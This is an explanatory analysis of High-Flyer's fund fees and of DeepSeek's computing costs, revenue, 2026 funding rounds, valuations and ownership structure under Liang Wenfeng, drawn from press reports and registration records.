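High-Flyer may still have earned performance fees in 2026, depending on when its contracts let it collect them. Some funds charge quarterly or half-yearly, others once a year, and many also charge when a client withdraws money. Managers normally keep collected fees even if the fund later falls. If High-Flyer's funds started the year with 70 billion yuan and all matched Xinhuai 500's first-half gain of about 23%, they had gained about 16 billion yuan by the end of June. A 20% fee collected then would have brought in about 3.2 billion yuan. If High-Flyer had waited until the end of October, it would have collected nothing on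 a product like Xinhuai 500, which by then had lost money for the year.

Collecting a fee in June would make the next one harder to earn, because the high-water mark is usually the fund's highest value on a date when the manager took a fee. After a June fee, Xinhuai 500 would have to gain about 51% from its October value before High-Flyer could collect another. If High-Flyer last collected a fee in December 2025, the fund would have to gain about 23%.

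The management fee also shrinks when the funds lose money. If all of High-Flyer's funds had done as badly as Xinhuai 500 by the end of October, 70 billion yuan would have fallen to about 57 billion, and a 1% fee would bring in less than 0.6 billion a year. Client withdrawals would reduce the fee further.

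## DeepSeek's costs and its turn to outside investors in 2026

In January 2026 Bloomberg compared High-Flyer's possible 2025 revenue of more than $700 million with DeepSeek's published budget of less than $6 million for training a model. Revenue on that scale would cover the training budget more than 100 times, but that budget is only a small part of what an AI laboratory costs to run. By 2026 DeepSeek was spending more on computing in an average month than it had in the whole of 2025.

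### What the $6 million paid for

The budget comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024 and later used as the basis for R1. The final training run took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours extending the length of text that V3 could handle and 5,000 on post-training, which made it useful as an assistant.

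The technical report excludes earlier research and trial runs from this total, which also leaves out salaries, the cost of serving users and the purchase price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each, although it could reuse them for later models. Huxiu gives an even smaller training cost for R1, about $294,000, but that covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

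High-Flyer had paid for much of the hardware DeepSeek needed years earlier. Its first AI cluster, Firefly 1 (萤火一号), had about 1,100 graphics chips and cost nearly 200 million yuan. Firefly 2, the 2021 cluster, had about 10,000 A100s and cost about 1 billion yuan, or roughly $155 million at the time. DeepSeek therefore started with computers that most new laboratories would have needed investors' money to buy.

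### Spending and revenue in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. It believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a number that neither company has confirmed.

People who knew DeepSeek's finances provided better figures in August 2026. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reported revenue of about 475 million yuan for January to July. Zhidongxi's (智东西) *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) relayed the article's figures for spending on AI infrastructure, which were about 1.2 billion yuan in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. The spending covers server rental and purchases of chips and other computing equipment.

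DeepSeek's net loss was much smaller, at 935 million yuan in 2025 and 715 million in January to July 2026. iFeng Tech's (凤凰网科技) *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warned against calculating a loss from revenue and infrastructure spending, because they measure different things. The gap is probably due to accounting, since companies normally spread a server's cost over several years. Most of the cost of the 2026 purchases will therefore reduce profits later, but DeepSeek still has to pay for the servers when it buys them.

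DeepSeek's costs, estimated by adding its revenue to its net loss, were roughly 1 billion yuan in 2025 and 1.2 billion in the first seven months of 2026. The 2025 total may leave out High-Flyer machines that DeepSeek used without paying the full cost. Zhang, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, described the loss as shrinking, but that compares seven months of 2026 with all of 2025. The average monthly loss grew from about 78 million yuan to 102 million.

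Huxiu estimated that a single training run of DeepSeek's V4 model cost more than $500 million. That is hard to believe if the figure covers only computing time, because DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and $500 million is about three times what it spent on infrastructure in all of 2025.

Revenue was growing quickly from a very low base, with the total for January to July about ten times that of 2025. In July The Information reported annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of $400 million to $500 million, or $33 million to $42 million a month. About half of the seven-month total may therefore have come in a single month. DeepSeek raised its prices in August. By September annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

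In the first seven months, DeepSeek kept 44.6% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of providing its services. At that margin, annual revenue of $1 billion would leave about 3 billion yuan for research, salaries and new computers, which is what DeepSeek was spending on infrastructure every two months.

### Whether High-Flyer could keep paying

High-Flyer could afford to fund DeepSeek in 2025. If Li Minghong's estimate is right, High-Flyer's fee revenue that year was about 5 billion yuan, four times DeepSeek's infrastructure spending. Li said the profits would pay for a bigger team and more computing power, which was reasonable on those numbers.

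Three months later, an AI entrepreneur quoted in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) was more doubtful, saying that Liang "can't indefinitely use funds from High-Flyer to subsidize DeepSeek." Both could be right, because Li was describing the benefit of one very good year and the entrepreneur was addressing how long the arrangement could last. DeepSeek's 2026 spending supports the entrepreneur's view, since the 11 billion yuan it spent in seven months was more than double High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025.

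### The first round

On 17 April 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek planned to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of more than $10 billion. By early June, the target had risen to about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and the valuation was at least five times higher. DeepSeek closed the round in mid-June with about 51 billion yuan.

Xu and Ao (2026) reported in *DeepSeek首轮融资或落地 梁文锋个人出资约200亿元* that Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. The internet company Tencent invested about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital invested about 3 billion each, and two smaller investment firms 1.5 billion each. China's National AI Industry Investment Fund invested about 0.98 billion.

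Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang's money came "out of his own pocket". High-Flyer's profits are the most obvious source, but no published record shows that the money came from them. Reporters also disagree about the source of DeepSeek's earlier funding. Dina (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that it came from High-Flyer's balance sheet, while The Information attributed it to Liang's personal wealth.

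Most of the outside investors gave up any say in the company. They invested through Hangzhou Chengli (杭州程砺), a limited partnership that holds DeepSeek shares on their behalf. They share in any gains, but the managing partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce, makes the decisions. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, so he controls the votes on shares that Tencent and the others paid for. The investors also agreed to keep their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange sooner. DoNews reported that they got no board seats.

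The state AI fund was the exception. It owns its DeepSeek shares directly and can vote them, but its stake after the round was only about 0.28%.

These terms removed most of what had put Liang off venture capital in 2023. An investor who can't vote or sell for five years has little power to demand a product. According to Jiang, Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent.

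### Why Liang changed course

DeepSeek's funding round closed before High-Flyer's heavy fund losses began in July, so it can't have been a response to them. People close to DeepSeek and the industry gave three other reasons for the round.

DeepSeek needed a market price for its staff's stock options. An option lets an employee buy shares at a set price, so its value depends on what the shares are worth. An industry insider told Liu that DeepSeek's employees had only the company's own valuation, which made their options hard to compare with a rival's offer. Competitors were offering pay packages worth double or more. Luo Fuli, a key contributor to V2, had left for Xiaomi in November 2025, and Guo Daya had reportedly joined ByteDance. According to Huxiu, companies were offering individual core researchers total pay of tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million.

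This explains the April plan well, because a $300 million sale is enough to set a price, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek then raised $7.4 billion.

Computing costs explain the size of the funding round better than DeepSeek's need to set a price for its share options. According to Huxiu, the company was moving its models from Nvidia's software to Huawei's and building its own data centres. It had spent 11 billion yuan by July.

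Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that Anthropic's release of a preview of Mythos in April had changed his mind. Anthropic, an American AI company, said the model was powerful enough to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. If Liang concluded that keeping up would take much more computing power, that would explain why the fundraising target grew so much within weeks. But the account depends on anonymous sources describing his motives. DeepSeek also already had reasons to raise money, so the release may have affected the amount it raised more than its decision to raise any.

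### The second round

DeepSeek began talks on a second round within weeks. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. The Information put the target at 50 billion yuan.

In late July DeepSeek told some prospective investors that it was suspending the deal. A supposed transcript of Liang's comments to investors had spread online. It included remarks about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the US in AI. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript, but its sources said the pause was partly due to Liang's frustration with the leak. High-Flyer's funds were losing heavily that month, but Bloomberg did not link the losses to the pause.

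The talks had resumed by late August. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the fundraising and had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors by the end of October. Tencent and CATL's group each invested about 10 billion yuan.

Chip prices were one reason for the increase. Zhidongxi, citing The Information, reported that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of fundraising. The higher price was more than five times what a similar server cost in most countries, because US export controls limited supply in China and memory chips were scarce everywhere. The whole 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 7,000 of these servers at the earlier price and about 5,550 at the later one.

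DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. Shares in two listed Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, had fallen sharply, partly because early investors sold once their lock-up periods ended. A laboratory that waited might find it much harder to raise money.

Investor demand made the larger round possible. STAR Market Daily's (科创板日报) *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reported that DeepSeek screened investors, gave them little information and refused almost all requests to change the terms. Some state-backed investors stayed out because their rules barred them from investing through such a partnership.

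State-backed investors supplied about 27% of the money in the second round, up from 2% in the first. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two financial firms, CICC and CITIC Securities, each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The state-backed investment works out to a little under 5% of DeepSeek. Nearly all of that stake carries no vote because, as Guo (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the second round used the same kind of partnership as the first.

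### What the registration records imply

Reports of DeepSeek's first-round valuation range from about 330 billion yuan in Yicai to 400 billion in Jiang's article. In July STAR Market Daily reported that, according to the company's share registrations, Chengli held 8.52% and the state AI fund 0.28%, a combined 8.8%. Outsiders had paid about 31 billion yuan for those stakes, so DeepSeek was worth about 352 billion yuan after the investment. The 400 billion figure looks too high.

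Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan for the second round, the same as most reports. The November records imply a slightly lower valuation of roughly 605 billion yuan, since the new shares make up about 17.4% of the company and were priced at 105.5 billion yuan.

Tencent's investment implies the same valuation. Tencent owns 9.5653% of a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to Zhidongxi's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). It therefore paid 10 billion yuan for about 1.65% of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at about 605 billion yuan. That valuation also equals the 500 billion yuan DeepSeek was reportedly seeking plus the money it raised.

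The records also help to show that Liang's total stake was 84.29% before he raised his direct holding from 1% to 34%, shortly before the first round. DoNews gave 84.29% as his total after the increase. The correction comes from working backwards from his stake after the second round, which IT Home's (IT之家) *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives as 67.42%. The table combines that figure with the shareholdings in China.com's *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026), and assumes that the ownership of Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership through which he holds most of his shares, did not change.

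| Stage | Liang's direct stake | Liang's total stake | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before his capital increase | 1% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Just before the first round | 34% | 89.5% | 0% |
| After the first round | 31.0% | 81.6% | 8.8% |
| After the second round | 25.6% | 67.4% | 24.7% |

None of the new shares registered in July went to Liang, so his 20 billion yuan may have paid for the earlier capital increase. If so, he paid less than a fifth of what the outside investors paid per share. Since he already owned most of DeepSeek, the new shares diluted mainly his existing holding.

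Liang's voting power exceeds his 67.4% stake because he also controls the votes of both investor partnerships. DoNews claimed that he held all the voting rights, which implies that he controls Ningbo Cheng'en too. If he does, the only votes outside his control are the state AI fund's 0.39%.

High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work but has no direct stake in the company. None of DeepSeek's five registered shareholders is a High-Flyer company, although Fan and Li described DeepSeek as owned by Zhejiang High-Flyer.

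### Listing plans

DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, according to a Reuters report cited in JRJ's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). In late September it appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture firm Hillhouse. Yicai reported market talk that DeepSeek would file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

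DeepSeek had not published a prospectus by late November. A prospectus would normally include several years of audited accounts and a list of dealings with related companies, so it could show how much High-Flyer contributed and whether it did so through gifts, loans or free use of its computers. Until DeepSeek publishes one, the spending and revenue figures depend mainly on anonymous sources.

### The sums side by side

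The table converts the amounts at the exchange rates of the time.

| Item | Billions of yuan | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's AI infrastructure spending, 2025 | 1.2 | $170 million |
| High-Flyer's estimated fee revenue, 2025 | about 5 | $700 million |
| DeepSeek's AI infrastructure spending, January to July 2026 | 11 | $1.6 billion |
| Liang's investment in the first round | 20 | $3.0 billion |
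| Outside money in the first round | 31 | $4.6 billion |
| Second round | 105.5 | $15.8 billion |

Even with no costs or taxes, High-Flyer would need about four years of fees at the 2025 level to match Liang's investment and about 21 years to match the second round. The two rounds together would cover about eight years of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending at its average rate from January to July 2026. The money will probably run out sooner because DeepSeek plans to expand its computing capacity.
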